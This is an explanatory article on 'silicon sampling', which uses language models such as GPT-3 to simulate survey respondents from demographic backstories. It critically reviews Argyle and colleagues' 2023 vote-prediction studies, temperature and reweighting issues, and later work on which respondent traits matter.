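# Simulating survey respondents with language models: reproducing votes and attitudes from demographic prompts

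## What silicon sampling is and what it assumes

Silicon sampling simulates an opinion survey with a language model, a program that continues a given text with probable words. A researcher describes a real survey respondent in a few sentences, has the model answer a survey question as that person, repeats this for everyone in the survey, and compares the simulated answers with the real ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) introduced the method and its name in *Out of One, Many*. They used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and three waves of the American National Election Studies (ANES), the main academic survey of US elections. They proposed, among other uses, trying out hypotheses cheaply before paying for human respondents.

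One prompt that Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 begins "I am a strong conservative. I support traditional values." The rest of the description, also in the first person, expresses support for a balanced budget, limited government and a strong military, opposition to abortion, and doubt about global warming. The prompt ends with "In 2016, I voted for", leaving GPT-3 to complete the sentence. Of the five completions printed in their supplement, four name Donald Trump and one names John Kasich, who lost the Republican primaries to Trump. For a prompt describing a strong liberal, three of the five completions name Hillary Clinton and two name Bernie Sanders.

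To simulate the ANES, the researchers replaced these general statements with the recorded traits of its respondents. A template turned each coded answer into a sentence, such as "Politically, I am a weak Republican" or "I am from Ohio". The 2016 template covered ten traits: race, ideology, party, age, gender, state, church attendance, interest in politics, whether the person discusses politics with family and friends, and how the American flag makes them feel. The part of a prompt that states these traits is called the backstory. Each prompt defines one simulated respondent, and the answers of all the simulated respondents form the silicon sample. Because the ANES also records how people voted, each simulated vote can be compared with a real one.

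### How a language model produces an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). In an example from Argyle and colleagues, "home" might have a high probability after "Can you come" and "bananas" a low one, while changing "come" to "eat" reverses the order. To write longer text, software draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A demographic backstory in the prompt likewise changes which continuations are probable.

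A researcher can draw a continuation, as in the example of the strong conservative, or use the token probabilities directly. Argyle and colleagues used the probabilities for the ANES votes. They added up the probabilities of all the tokens that referred to one candidate ("Trump", "trump", "Donald" and so on), did the same for the opponent, and rescaled the two sums to add to one. If Trump's tokens held 0.45 of the probability and Clinton's 0.15, with the other 0.40 on unrelated words, the simulated respondent would count as 75% Trump and 25% Clinton.

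When software draws tokens, a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favors the most probable ones. The model computes a score zᵢ for each token, and the software draws that token with a probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 1, the draws follow the model's own probabilities. Near 0, the software almost always draws the most probable token, and above 1, the draws are spread more evenly. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 70% and 30%, it will produce them in about 77% and 23% of draws at a temperature of 0.7, and in about 60% and 40% at a temperature of 2. Argyle and colleagues set the temperature to 0.7 when they generated text and did not tune it. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), most survey simulations use 0.7 as a compromise between reproducible and varied answers. However, any temperature below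 1 inflates majorities even when the model's probabilities are right.

The version of GPT-3 that Argyle and colleagues used was a base model, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text. Most models in use today are instruction-tuned, which means that developers have trained a base model further to follow users' prompts. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out that this training also changes how the model writes. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes a second stage that often follows, in which the model is adjusted to increase a reward based on a ranking of its answers. This suits an assistant, whose user wants one good answer, but a survey researcher wants the whole spread of answers that a group of people would give, including the unpopular ones. Researchers cannot always choose between the two types, because developers do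 not release base versions of the most capable models, as *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) notes.

### The surveys

This research repeatedly uses four American surveys. The ANES has interviewed voters around presidential elections since 1948, usually once before the vote and once after it. For its American Trends Panel, the Pew Research Center recruits a standing group of adults at random and questions them online in numbered waves, each on its own topics. The General Social Survey, which NORC at the University of Chicago has run since 1972, repeats many of its questions on social attitudes from one round to the next. The Cooperative Election Study questions tens of thousands of people online around each federal election, enough for researchers to analyze single states and fairly small groups.

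All four surveys publish anonymous records of individual respondents, so a researcher can see each person's combination of traits and answers. The records also include weights that correct for groups the survey reached too rarely or too often.

### From simulated answers to a vote share

Much of a language model's training text comes from the internet, and the people who write there do not mirror the electorate. A vote share drawn from the model without any backstories would reflect that skewed mix of writers. Argyle and colleagues deal with this by splitting the wanted share into two parts:

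P(V) = Σ_B P(V | B) · P(B)

Here V is a vote for a given candidate and B is a backstory. P(B) is the share of the population with that backstory, and P(V | B) is the share of those people who vote for the candidate. The researcher takes P(B) from a representative survey and P(V | B) from the model. To compute the sum, the researcher can run the model once for each ANES respondent and take the weighted average of the results, without listing every possible backstory.

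Suppose that 60% of an electorate is older voters, of whom 55% vote Republican, and 40% is younger voters, of whom 40% do. The Republican share is 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 40% = 49%. Suppose the model estimates each group's share correctly, but 30% of its training text comes from older writers and 70% from younger ones. Weighting the groups by that mix gives 0.3 × 55% + 0.7 × 40% = 44.5%. The 4.5-point error comes entirely from the mix, so using the survey's mix instead removes it.

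Pollsters have long used the same sum in a method called multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) traces to the statistician Andrew Gelman in 1997. They turn to it when a national survey has too few respondents in a state or district to say much about the place directly. Marbach (2026), in *Bounding MrP*, describes its two steps. The researcher first fits a statistical model to the survey answers, predicting opinion from traits such as age, gender and education. The researcher then uses it to predict opinion in every cell of the population, for instance female university graduates aged 25 to 34 in one county, and adds the cells up by their size:

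θ = Σ_c π_c · y_c

The cell's population share π_c corresponds to P(B), and the predicted opinion y_c corresponds to P(V | B). The two methods differ in where y_c comes from. In MRP, the researcher estimates it from human answers to the survey question, so more interviews improve the estimate and standard statistical methods give its uncertainty. A plain silicon sample is not fitted to human answers to that question, so it relies on the model's training text containing, in some form, how opinion on the question varies between groups.

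Population weights are easier to obtain for silicon sampling than for MRP. MRP needs the population share of every combination of traits, but Marbach points out that published census tables for small areas cross only a handful of traits, for privacy reasons. Censuses also rarely ask about party identification, one of the strongest predictors of opinion. Researchers usually fill these gaps with assumptions, for example that two traits are statistically independent, while Marbach computes the full range of estimates that the published tables allow. A silicon sample built from ANES records avoids this problem because each record already includes party alongside age, race and other traits. However, it inherits the survey's errors about who makes up the population, and the gaps in census data become a problem again when estimating opinion in a state where the ANES interviewed only a few dozen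 people.

### What reweighting cannot repair

The method works, as Argyle and colleagues put it, "as long as GPT-3 models the conditional distribution" of votes given backstories well. Everything hangs on this condition. Return to the electorate of older and younger voters, keep the correct 60/40 mix, and let the model put the older group's Republican share at 65% when it should be 55%. The estimate becomes 0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 40 = 55%, six points too high, and no adjustment of the weights is in order because the weights are already right. In general the error in the total is

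Σ_B P(B) · [P_model(V | B) − P_true(V | B)]

which is the average of the subgroup errors, each counted by the size of its group.

Errors of opposite sign cancel in such an average. If the model puts older voters at 65% and younger ones at 25%, the total comes to 49%, which is the true figure, even though the estimate is ten points too high for older voters and fifteen too low for younger ones. In an electorate with 30% older voters, the same two estimates give a total of 37%, against a true 44.5%. A correct topline (the share of the whole sample giving an answer) is therefore weak evidence that the condition holds.

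Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three base models with their further-trained versions on 59 economic questions from a 2019 wave of Pew's panel. Differences between groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, were about 70% of their human size in the base models and roughly double their human size in the further-trained versions. In the example, the 15-point gap between older and younger voters would shrink to about 10 points with the base models or grow to about 30 with the further-trained ones. Some researchers try to correct such exaggeration afterwards. *PoSSUM* (2025), a protocol that uses language models to survey social-media users, fits an MRP model to the simulated answers, partly because stereotyping can overstate the link between traits and votes. The MRP model's smoothing only partly corrects this, and smoothing alone does not show the true size of the gap.

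A related difficulty is that P(V | B) can change over time, while a model's training text spans many years. Weak Republicans in Ohio, for example, may vote differently in 2026 than they did in 2016. Grief-Albert and colleagues asked models trained on text up to 2024 or 2025 about a survey from 2019, and they consider it unclear whether the answers reflect one period or a blend of several. Updating the population weights brings the mix of people up to date but doesn't change their simulated opinions.

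Pipelines that draw one answer per simulated respondent also need the draws to vary as much as the people in the group do. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They paired 20 questions from Pew's surveys with five simulated respondents and put each of the 100 combinations to the model 50 times. In 57% of the combinations, all 50 answers were the same. These were attitude questions with five possible answers, and the prompts stated only race, sex, age, education, income and party, so people matching the same prompt could easily disagree. Identical answers would be reasonable for some other questions, such as how strong Republicans vote, because nearly all of them vote Republican. In the two-group electorate, a model that always returned each group's majority answer would turn 55%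 into 100% and 40% into zero, giving a total of 60% when the true figure is 49%.

Raising the temperature does not solve this. On simple test tasks, such as producing two letters in a 70/30 ratio, Jang and colleagues found gaps of more than 14 between the scores of the top two tokens. Recovering a 70/30 split from a gap of 14 would take a temperature near 17, but OpenAI's interface stops at 2. Base models did better in all three model families they compared, but also missed some targets badly.

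### Algorithmic fidelity and its four criteria

Silicon sampling depends on a property that Argyle and colleagues call algorithmic fidelity. They define it as the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social context in a model mirror those in a range of human groups. In their account, a model trained on human text holds many distributions of answers, each tied to a kind of person, and a suitable backstory selects among them. They look for a match between the model's answers to a backstory and the answers of the people who fit it, and do not claim that a model can reproduce a specific individual.

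"Out of One, Many" sets four criteria for simulating survey respondents with a language model. The social science Turing test requires that readers cannot tell the model's responses from human ones. Backward continuity requires that the response fit the backstory in the prompt well enough for a reader to infer it, for example by guessing the writer's party from a list of words about Democrats. Forward continuity requires that the response follow naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content, so a request for four words should produce four words that the person described might use. Pattern correspondence requires that the simulated answers show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behavior as human data, such as the same link between churchgoing and the vote.

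Only pattern correspondence directly tests the model's estimate of P(V | B). A model could meet the other criteria and still predict a 90/10 split in a group that splits 60/40, because each response on its own would read like something a member of the group might write. Stereotyping may even help a model meet the backward continuity criterion, because a reader can recognize a caricature of a Republican more easily than a lukewarm Republican. The criteria on text matter more when researchers study the wording itself, such as how partisans describe each other.

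Argyle and colleagues deliberately attach no numbers to the criteria. They argue that the right statistic depends on the data and on each discipline's standards, and that the best measure is repeated support across data sources, measures and groups. Failing one criterion lowers confidence in a model, and failing several lowers it further. This is reasonable for a first proposal, but it doesn't specify what result would count as failure. Two researchers could disagree about whether a model with a six-point error among independents has fidelity, and they couldn't use the definition to settle it. The definition also leaves open whether good results on presidential votes justify using the same model for attitudes to immigration, or whether a failure in one small group should count against the rest of the sample.

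Two years later, several of the same researchers urged social scientists to treat validating model output as a question of scientific inference, meaning what the output lets them conclude about real people (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025, *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*). Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, still found limited guidance on when simulations support valid conclusions about human behavior. They say that better prompts and further training can make simulated answers useful for exploratory work, but that these fixes come without formal statistical guarantees. A pollster who needs to estimate the vote within two points requires much higher fidelity than a student looking for a hypothesis to test, and each still has to decide how much is enough.

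## The 2023 studies with GPT-3

Argyle and colleagues tested GPT-3 against their four criteria in three studies. In the first, GPT-3 wrote short lists of words about the two parties. In the second, it completed a sentence about a presidential vote. In the third, it answered one question of a mock interview after reading a real person's answers to the rest. The researchers used the largest version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). That model is now six years old, and its scores are useful mainly as a starting point. The study designs remain more useful than the scores, and some results in the appendices change how the main results should be interpreted.

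### Study 1: four words about each party

The human answers came from an earlier survey, "Pigeonholing Partisans", which Busby had helped to run. Respondents wrote four words to describe Republicans and four to describe Democrats. Argyle and colleagues kept the 2,107 people who had also stated their party, ethnicity, gender, income and age, and wrote a backstory for each. The template replaced numbers with words, sometimes oddly. It described a 30-year-old as "middle-aged", a 45-year-old as "old", and anyone earning less than $15,000 a year as "very poor". Each prompt ended with a phrase introducing four words about one of the parties, followed by "1.", so that GPT-3 would most likely continue with a list.

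For a young, upper-class, conservative white man, GPT-3 described Democrats as "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist". For an extremely liberal Hispanic man, it described Republicans as "Ignorant", "Racist", "Misogynist" and "Homophobic". Some people refused the task or wrote whole paragraphs, and GPT-3 occasionally did the same. After removing such answers, the researchers had 3,592 human lists and 4,083 from GPT-3, or 7,675 in all.

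They then hired 2,873 people through Lucid, an online survey platform, to judge the lists. Each judge read eight lists, guessed whether the writer was a Republican, a Democrat or an independent, and rated the tone and content. The judges learned only afterwards that a computer had written some of the lists. They then read eight more and guessed whether a person or a computer had written each one.

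Judges attributed 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of the GPT-3 lists to a person, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.44). GPT-3 therefore passed the social science Turing test. The test was easy, though, because four words give a judge little evidence, and the judges mistook nearly two in five human lists for computer-generated ones.

Guessing the writer's party tests backward continuity. Judges guessed correctly for 59.5% of the human lists and 52.2% of GPT-3's, compared with the third expected from random guessing among three answers. GPT-3's lists therefore carried a clear partisan signal, though a weaker one than the human lists.

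According to the supplement, these percentages are regression estimates for a white, non-Hispanic Democratic woman of average age and income. In the same regression, the success rate is 9.7 points lower for lists by Republicans and 28.5 points lower for lists by independents. For an otherwise identical independent, the estimated rate is about 31% for human lists and 24% for GPT-3's, no better than blind guessing. The headline figures therefore apply to partisans, and mostly to Democrats.

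The ratings of content were also close. Judges found personality traits in 72.6% of human lists and 66.8% of GPT-3's, and called 38.6% of human lists and 39.9% of GPT-3's extreme. Argyle and colleagues see remarkable consistency in these ratings. The largest difference, which they do not discuss in the main text, is that GPT-3's lists mentioned social groups 7.8 points more often, a gap about eleven times its standard error. One printed example suggests a reason. Given the backstory of a poor, old, liberal white woman and asked about Democrats, GPT-3 produced "Liberal", "Young", "Female" and "Poor", three of which repeat the backstory. A single example proves little, but copying from the prompt would help judges guess the writer's party even if the model had learned nothing about how such people talk.

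### Study 2: predicting votes

The second study compared the votes GPT-3 predicted with those that ANES respondents reported in 2012, 2016 and 2020. The ten-trait backstories closely followed the survey's wording. When a respondent had skipped a question, the template left out the corresponding sentence. Ideology was often missing, including for 22.7% of the 2016 respondents. The flag question and state of residence were not yet available for 2020, so those backstories had at most eight traits.

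Each prompt ended with a phrase such as "In the 2016 presidential election, I voted for". GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, before the 2020 nominations, so in the 2020 prompts the researchers first named Trump as the Republican candidate and Joe Biden as the Democratic one. This makes the 2020 task easier, because a model given "I am a strong Republican" only needs to match the party to the name.

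The researchers inferred GPT-3's votes from token probabilities rather than from generated text. They requested the probabilities of the 100 most likely next tokens and searched those tokens for two lists of words. The list for Trump in 2016 contained "trump", "donald", "republican" and "conservative", in upper and lower case. Clinton's contained "clinton", "hillary", "rodham", "senator", "democrat", "democratic" and "liberal". The researchers then summed and rescaled the probabilities of the listed words, ignoring every other token.

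Because other tokens were ignored, a continuation naming Bernie Sanders, such as the one GPT-3 had produced for the strong liberal, would have counted for nobody, and the remaining probability, once rescaled, would have gone to Clinton. The restriction is fair in one respect, since the ANES figures also cover only the two main candidates. But it leaves unknown how much probability GPT-3 placed on other names and on continuations that were not votes.

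The supplement includes six of the resulting predictions. GPT-3 gave a 29-year-old white churchgoing man from Louisiana, a strong Republican, a 96% probability of voting for Trump. The probability was 77% for a 26-year-old man from Arkansas who was a weak Republican, 25% for a woman from Mississippi who leaned Democratic, and 10% for a 58-year-old Black man from New York who was a strong Democrat. In the last step, the researchers coded everyone with a probability above 0.50 as a Republican voter and everyone below it as a Democratic voter. This made it possible to compare each simulated vote with a real one, but it discarded the model's uncertainty, so the men from Louisiana and Arkansas count the same despite their different probabilities.

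#### Overall shares

GPT-3 put the Republican share of the two-party vote at 39.1% in 2012, 43.2% in 2016 and 47.2% in 2020, compared with 40.4%, 47.7% and 41.2% among the ANES respondents. It was 1.3 points too low for Mitt Romney, 4.5 too low for Trump in 2016 and 6.0 too high for him in 2020. Argyle and colleagues describe this as a mild overall bias, which is reasonable for a model not trained for the task. But a six-point error in one candidate's share would be too large for a pollster, because it moves the margin between two candidates by twelve points. It is also unclear whether GPT-3's figures are averages of the probabilities or of the votes assigned after the cutoff, and the two can differ.

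Argyle and colleagues measured how well GPT-3 matched the votes of ANES respondents, not how well it forecast elections. Romney won about 48% of the national two-party vote in 2012, but 40.4% among the ANES respondents. In 2020 Trump won 47.7%, and GPT-3's estimate was within a point of that result, even though it was the worst of the three by the paper's own standard. That was luck, since the model received the traits of the ANES respondents and should have reproduced their votes.

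#### Agreement person by person

The main evidence in the second study is that the simulated vote matched the reported vote for 85% of respondents in 2012, 87% in 2016 and 89% in 2020. The researchers also computed a tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that a continuous leaning lies behind each yes-or-no vote and estimates how closely the two leanings are correlated. It was 0.90 in 2012, 0.92 in 2016 and 0.94 in 2020.

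The correlation rose from one election to the next, while the error in the overall share grew from 1.3 to 6.0 points. Both can happen if GPT-3 ranks voters correctly from most Democratic to most Republican but places everyone a little too far to the right. The ranking still produces a high correlation, but the predicted total is too Republican. A high correlation is therefore evidence that the model captures differences between voters, but little evidence that it correctly predicts how many votes each candidate gets.

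Results varied widely between groups. The table gives the share of matching votes and, after the slash, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Group | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 0.85 / 0.69 | 0.87 / 0.73 | 0.89 / 0.77 |
| Strong partisans | 0.97 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 0.95 |
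| Independents who lean to a party | 0.85 / 0.70 | 0.87 / 0.74 | 0.89 / 0.79 |
| Weak partisans | 0.74 / 0.45 | 0.74 / 0.46 | 0.82 / 0.63 |
| Pure independents | 0.59 / 0.16 | 0.62 / 0.25 | 0.53 / 0.02 |
| Black respondents | 0.97 / 0.31 | 0.96 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.49 |
| Hispanic respondents | 0.86 / 0.63 | 0.90 / 0.73 | 0.83 / 0.63 |

GPT-3's predictions match the votes of strong partisans 97% of the time in every year. For pure independents, who lean to neither party, the match is 59% in 2012, 62% in 2016 and 53% in 2020, the last of which is practically chance. Argyle and colleagues cite political science research finding that these voters are the most torn between the parties, the least informed and interested, and the least likely to vote. On this account, anyone would have trouble predicting their votes.

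That may well be right, but the data cannot confirm it. If independents split 60 to 40 and nothing in their backstories separates the two camps, the best possible predictor would assign everyone the majority's vote and be right 60% of the time, which is about what GPT-3 achieved in 2012 and 2016. If the backstories do contain useful information, GPT-3 failed to use it. Distinguishing these two cases would require a second predictor, such as a regression fitted to the same traits, and the paper doesn't include one. By the same reasoning, anyone who knows a strong partisan's party can easily predict their vote, so the high scores in that row are weak evidence of any ability specific to a language model.

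Among Black respondents in 2012, GPT-3's predictions agreed with 97% of reported votes, similar to the result for strong partisans, but kappa was only 0.31. Nearly all Black voters in the survey chose Obama, so a predictor that always answered "Obama" would score almost as well without distinguishing between voters. The same problem affects high agreement in any one-sided group, and Argyle and colleagues use it to explain why correlations for strong Democrats look low when agreement is nearly complete.

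In the supplement, the researchers removed elements of the backstory and found that party was the most predictive single trait, though no single trait accounted for all of GPT-3's accuracy. They also ran the task on other language models from five families. The largest models generally did best, but one with 6 billion parameters came close to GPT-3, which has 175 billion, so predicting an American's vote from party, ideology and race evidently did not require the most capable model of the time.

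### Study 3: the twelfth answer

For the third study, the researchers broadened the test from a vote between two named candidates to twelve questions from the 2016 ANES: gender, race, age, education, church attendance, feelings about the flag, whether the person discusses politics, interest in politics, ideology, party, whether the person voted, and for whom. They wrote these as an interview in which an interviewer reads out each question and its permitted answers, and a respondent labeled "Me" replies. GPT-3 received a real respondent's answers to eleven questions and had to supply the answer to the twelfth, which always came last.

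The researchers repeated this with each question in turn as the missing one, which made more than 50,000 prompts for 4,270 respondents. This time GPT-3 generated up to five tokens of text at a temperature of 0.7, and a program compared the text with the permitted answers. Text that matched none of them counted as a missing answer. GPT-3 failed to give a valid answer in 2.7% of cases on average, but in 14.3% for education. ANES respondents left 9.3% of the same items unanswered on average.

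Argyle and colleagues compared the associations between answers rather than checking whether each simulated answer matched the real one. They used Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two answers are related on a scale from 0 to 1. In the human data, for example, V is 0.47 between party and vote and 0.04 between gender and church attendance. For GPT-3, they paired the model's answer to one question with the respondent's real answer to another. They counted turnout and vote choice as one item, which left eleven items and 110 pairs to compare.

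The third study included only the 1,782 respondents with a valid human and simulated answer to every question, or 42% of the survey. This avoids comparing different sets of people, but it also favors the politically engaged. About nine in ten of those included had voted, and about nine in ten discussed politics. In the second study, GPT-3 had matched the 2016 votes of respondents who were very interested in politics 93% of the time, and those of uninterested respondents 75% of the time, so the third study leaves out many of the people whose votes GPT-3 was worst at predicting.

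#### What a mean difference of 0.026 contains

GPT-3's values of V were on average 0.026 lower than the human ones. Argyle and colleagues call the overall pattern a "stunning correspondence". Strong links in the human data tend to be strong in GPT-3's answers too. For party and vote, V is 0.37 in GPT-3's answers and 0.47 in the human data, and for ideology and party it is 0.32 and 0.37.

The average understates the size of GPT-3's errors, because pairs where it overstated a link offset pairs where it understated one. If the direction of the errors is ignored, the tables in the supplement give an average error of about 0.054, twice the headline figure. Some errors are large. Interest in politics and discussing politics have a V of 0.40 among people, but 0.16 when GPT-3 supplied the answer about discussing politics. The V for ideology and churchgoing fell from 0.28 to 0.07 when GPT-3 supplied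 the answer about church. GPT-3's answers also linked discussing politics to attending church (0.18), although people who discuss politics attend about as often as people who don't (0.01).

The pairs involving age also make GPT-3's match with the human data look better than it is. Twenty of the 110 pairs involve age, and nearly all of them match closely, with both sources near 0.2. These values seem to come from treating every year of age as a separate category. With 73 possible ages and 1,781 respondents (the number in the supplement's tables), age and an unrelated answer would then produce a V of about √(72/1781), or 0.20, by chance, so agreement at that level shows only that both tables have the same size. Across the other 90 pairs, GPT-3's value differs from the human value by about 0.06 on average, and the average human value is about 0.15, so the typical error is around two fifths of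 the association GPT-3 was meant to reproduce.

GPT-3 still separated the strongest links from most of the weak ones without any training on the survey. This is evidence of pattern correspondence, though weaker than the mean difference of 0.026 suggests.

#### The simulated sample itself

The appendices also describe GPT-3's answers to each question, which look little like those in the ANES. The published supplement gives most shares to only one decimal place, so the proportion of white respondents appears as 1.0. The 2022 preprint by Argyle and colleagues has the exact figures for race, gender and the vote for "someone else".

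| | ANES respondents | GPT-3's answers |
|---|---|---|
| White | 80.3% | 97.4% |
| Male | 48.1% | 75.9% |
| Average age | 50.1 | 35.5 |
| Graduate degree | about 20% | 0.2% |
| Voted for "someone else", among voters | 7.8% | 52.3% |

Some simulated respondents had ages impossible for a voter, as low as 0. Half of the simulated voters rejected both Clinton and Trump, compared with about one in thirteen voters in the survey.

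Associations can stay the same despite such errors because Cramér's V adjusts for how common each answer is. For example, if 20 of 100 liberals and 80 of 100 conservatives vote for Trump, his share is 50% and V between ideology and vote is 0.6. If a model instead has no liberals and 53 conservatives voting for him, his share drops to 26.5%, but V is still 0.6. In both cases, conservatives are much more likely than liberals to vote for Trump. V reflects this difference but not the loss of nearly half his voters.

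The design also helped, because one side of every pair was a real answer. The tables used to calculate GPT-3's values of V therefore still contained the true mix of races, ages and parties on that side. When the researchers repeated the analysis with simulated answers on both sides, they found a highly similar pattern, with more noise.

There is a good argument that the wrong shares for race, gender and age are not a serious problem, because in ordinary silicon sampling the researcher takes these traits from the survey instead of having the model predict them. A model that wrongly predicts "white" for most people may still reproduce the differences between Black and white voters once the prompt states the race.

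The defense does not extend to the vote, which a silicon sample is supposed to estimate. GPT-3 was given the same people's party, ideology, race and religion, yet more than half of its simulated voters picked an option that few real voters picked. In the second study, with largely the same traits from the same survey, it had come within five points of Trump's share. The main difference was how the researchers obtained the answer. The second study compared only the words that pointed to two candidates, while the other offered three options and accepted what GPT-3 wrote. The good result for 2016 therefore depended on both the model and the way its output was read.

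#### Temperature

The researchers reran the third study once at a temperature of 0.001 and once at 1.0. At 0.001, where GPT-3 almost always gives its most likely answer, the mean difference in V rose to 0.048, from 0.026 at 0.7, and GPT-3 now overstated the associations. It also identified every respondent as white, so the researchers could not calculate V for its answers about race. At 1.0, the mean difference was 0.029, close to the result at 0.7, but more answers fell outside the permitted options and only 1,022 complete cases remained, compared with 2,419 at 0.001.

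Argyle and colleagues take this as some evidence that the associations do not depend on the temperature. The three runs cover different sets of respondents, so they are hard to compare closely, and the check covers only associations. Temperature can explain part of the error in the shares. If GPT-3 had assigned each respondent the correct 80% chance of being white, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 would have raised the white share to about 88%. The share reached 97.4%, so most of the excess must have another cause. Lowering the temperature only enlarges an existing majority, so it cannot turn a 48% male sample into a 76% male one.

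### What the authors claimed, and what others claimed for them

Argyle and colleagues make their claim about groups rather than individuals. The agreement rates in their second study, which compare votes person by person, do not entirely fit this claim. Argyle and colleagues decline to make such comparisons in the third study, which fits the claim more closely.

The uses they propose are mostly preparatory. Before collecting human data, a researcher could try out question wordings, choose between measures, find relationships worth studying further and draft an analysis plan. The low price makes this attractive. GPT-3's answers cost $29 for the first study, $75 for the second and $1,428 for the third, whose long interviews had to be processed twelve times. These sums cover only the final runs. Argyle told The Daily Universe, in *BYU study suggests AI can predict election outcomes*, that a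 single traditional person-to-person survey typically costs at least as much as the whole first study.

They attach the condition that researchers should first establish algorithmic fidelity for the given model in the given domain. Elsewhere they go further and write that language models can serve "prior to or in the absence of human data". The two statements are compatible if the human data are missing only for a new question, in a domain where the model has already done well on other questions. But they don't specify where a domain ends. The third study stayed within American politics and used the same 2016 respondents, yet its result for the same vote was far worse.

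Public accounts of the work mostly left out the condition. Brigham Young University, where the authors worked, announced it in March 2023 under the title *Can AI predict how you'll vote in the next election?*, followed by "New study says yes". According to the announcement, the research proves that artificial intelligence can answer complex survey questions "just like a real human". The studies had not shown that GPT-3 could predict a future election. Of the three elections they covered, two took place before the end of GPT-3's training text, and the third was over by the time the paper appeared. In the same announcement, Busby said of the technology, "It's not replacing humans", and recommended it for testing surveys and messages in advance.

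The authors were sometimes more careful in interviews. Argyle told The Daily Universe, the university's student newspaper, that she was unsure how GPT-3 would perform outside national partisan elections, and that major polling firms would probably not switch to purely synthetic polling. Wingate, a computer scientist and co-author, said in the same article that the team could "absolutely" rerun the experiments for a hypothetical 2024 election and make predictions. He also described the 2020 output as close to the actual election results, although the published comparison was with survey respondents.

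The university suggested that simulated respondents could stand in for populations that are difficult to reach, and Fox News' *Artificial intelligence could put jobs in jeopardy* passed the idea on to a wider audience. This use deserves particular caution because researchers have the fewest human answers from these groups, so they are least able to check the simulations' accuracy first. The groups that GPT-3 simulated best in 2023 were strong partisans and people very interested in politics, who are among the easiest to survey.

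Companies soon went beyond the preparatory uses. The survey company Verasight (2025) reported that by mid-2025 some start-ups were reaching high valuations by offering AI models as replacements for human respondents.

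## Choosing what to tell the model about each respondent

Argyle and colleagues did not optimize the ten-trait template they used to predict ANES votes with GPT-3, and they expect that a better choice of traits would improve the results. A researcher who builds a silicon sample must decide which traits to state, how to word them, and whether to copy them from real people or generate them from population figures. More recent studies replace the handful of traits with hours of recorded answers from each person.

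### Which traits carry the information

To see what each trait contributed, Argyle and colleagues repeated the 2016 vote predictions without one or two traits, and then with only one. Without any backstory, all the prompts were identical, so every simulated respondent cast the same vote and agreement with the survey was no better than chance. Party was the best single predictor but could not replace the full backstory. GPT-3 could also predict votes from ideology. Adding the respondent's state or interest in politics made the predictions slightly worse.

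Without party and ideology, the other eight traits together still predicted votes better than any single trait. Argyle and colleagues call these traits demographic factors, but they include how the American flag makes the respondent feel, interest in politics, and discussing politics with family and friends. The result therefore doesn't show how well GPT-3 would do with race, gender, age and state alone.

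Presidential votes are also unusually easy to simulate, because party identification predicts them closely. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) removed traits in a similar way for ten other questions from the 2020 ANES, on subjects such as climate change, refugees and gun regulation. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini eight traits, those used by Argyle and colleagues minus the flag and the state. They compared the simulated and human shares for each answer using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of shares are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

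| Backstory | Average divergence from human answers |
|---|---|
| All eight traits | 0.090 |
| Without ideology | 0.098 |
| Without ideology and party | 0.186 |
| No traits | 0.265 |

The full backstory lowers the divergence by 0.175, and party and ideology account for 0.096 of that, or 55%. Removing only ideology (second row) has almost no effect, but the prompt still includes party, which conveys much of the same information. The table has no row for a backstory that omits only party, so it doesn't show which of the two matters more.

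The remaining six traits also brought the toplines closer to the human ones. But when Chapala and colleagues compared simulated groups with the matching human groups, only party and ideology substantially reproduced the differences between groups. The gain from each of the other traits was about a tenth as large. Telling the model that someone is Black or attends church did little to give the simulated respondent the views of Black people or churchgoers.

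Part of this weakness comes from how Chapala and colleagues built their sample. They drew each trait separately, so their simulated Black respondents had the same mix of parties as everyone else, although most Black Americans who identify with a party are Democrats. The simulated group would have differed from the human one even if the model had handled race perfectly.

### What remains without the political answers

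Party and ideology are answers to political survey questions, unlike demographic facts such as age, so a silicon sample that depends on them uses some political opinions to predict others. That can be useful when a survey has already recorded both, but it is of little help to a researcher who has only census data. It also does not show that the model can reproduce how opinion varies with age, race or education.

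Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, tested backstories without political traits. They took 31 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey, an international survey of social attitudes, and described each respondent by gender, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity. Two models answered every question with and without the backstory. Llama-2-13B matched the respondent's answer 36.6% of the time with the backstory and 37.0% without it. Qwen3-4B matched 39.8% with it and 39.1% without it. Random guessing would match 27.3%. Neither model's difference was statistically significant. The backstories shifted the scores most in the smallest groups, where estimates are noisy. Both models are small, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so a stronger model might make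 better use of the same traits.

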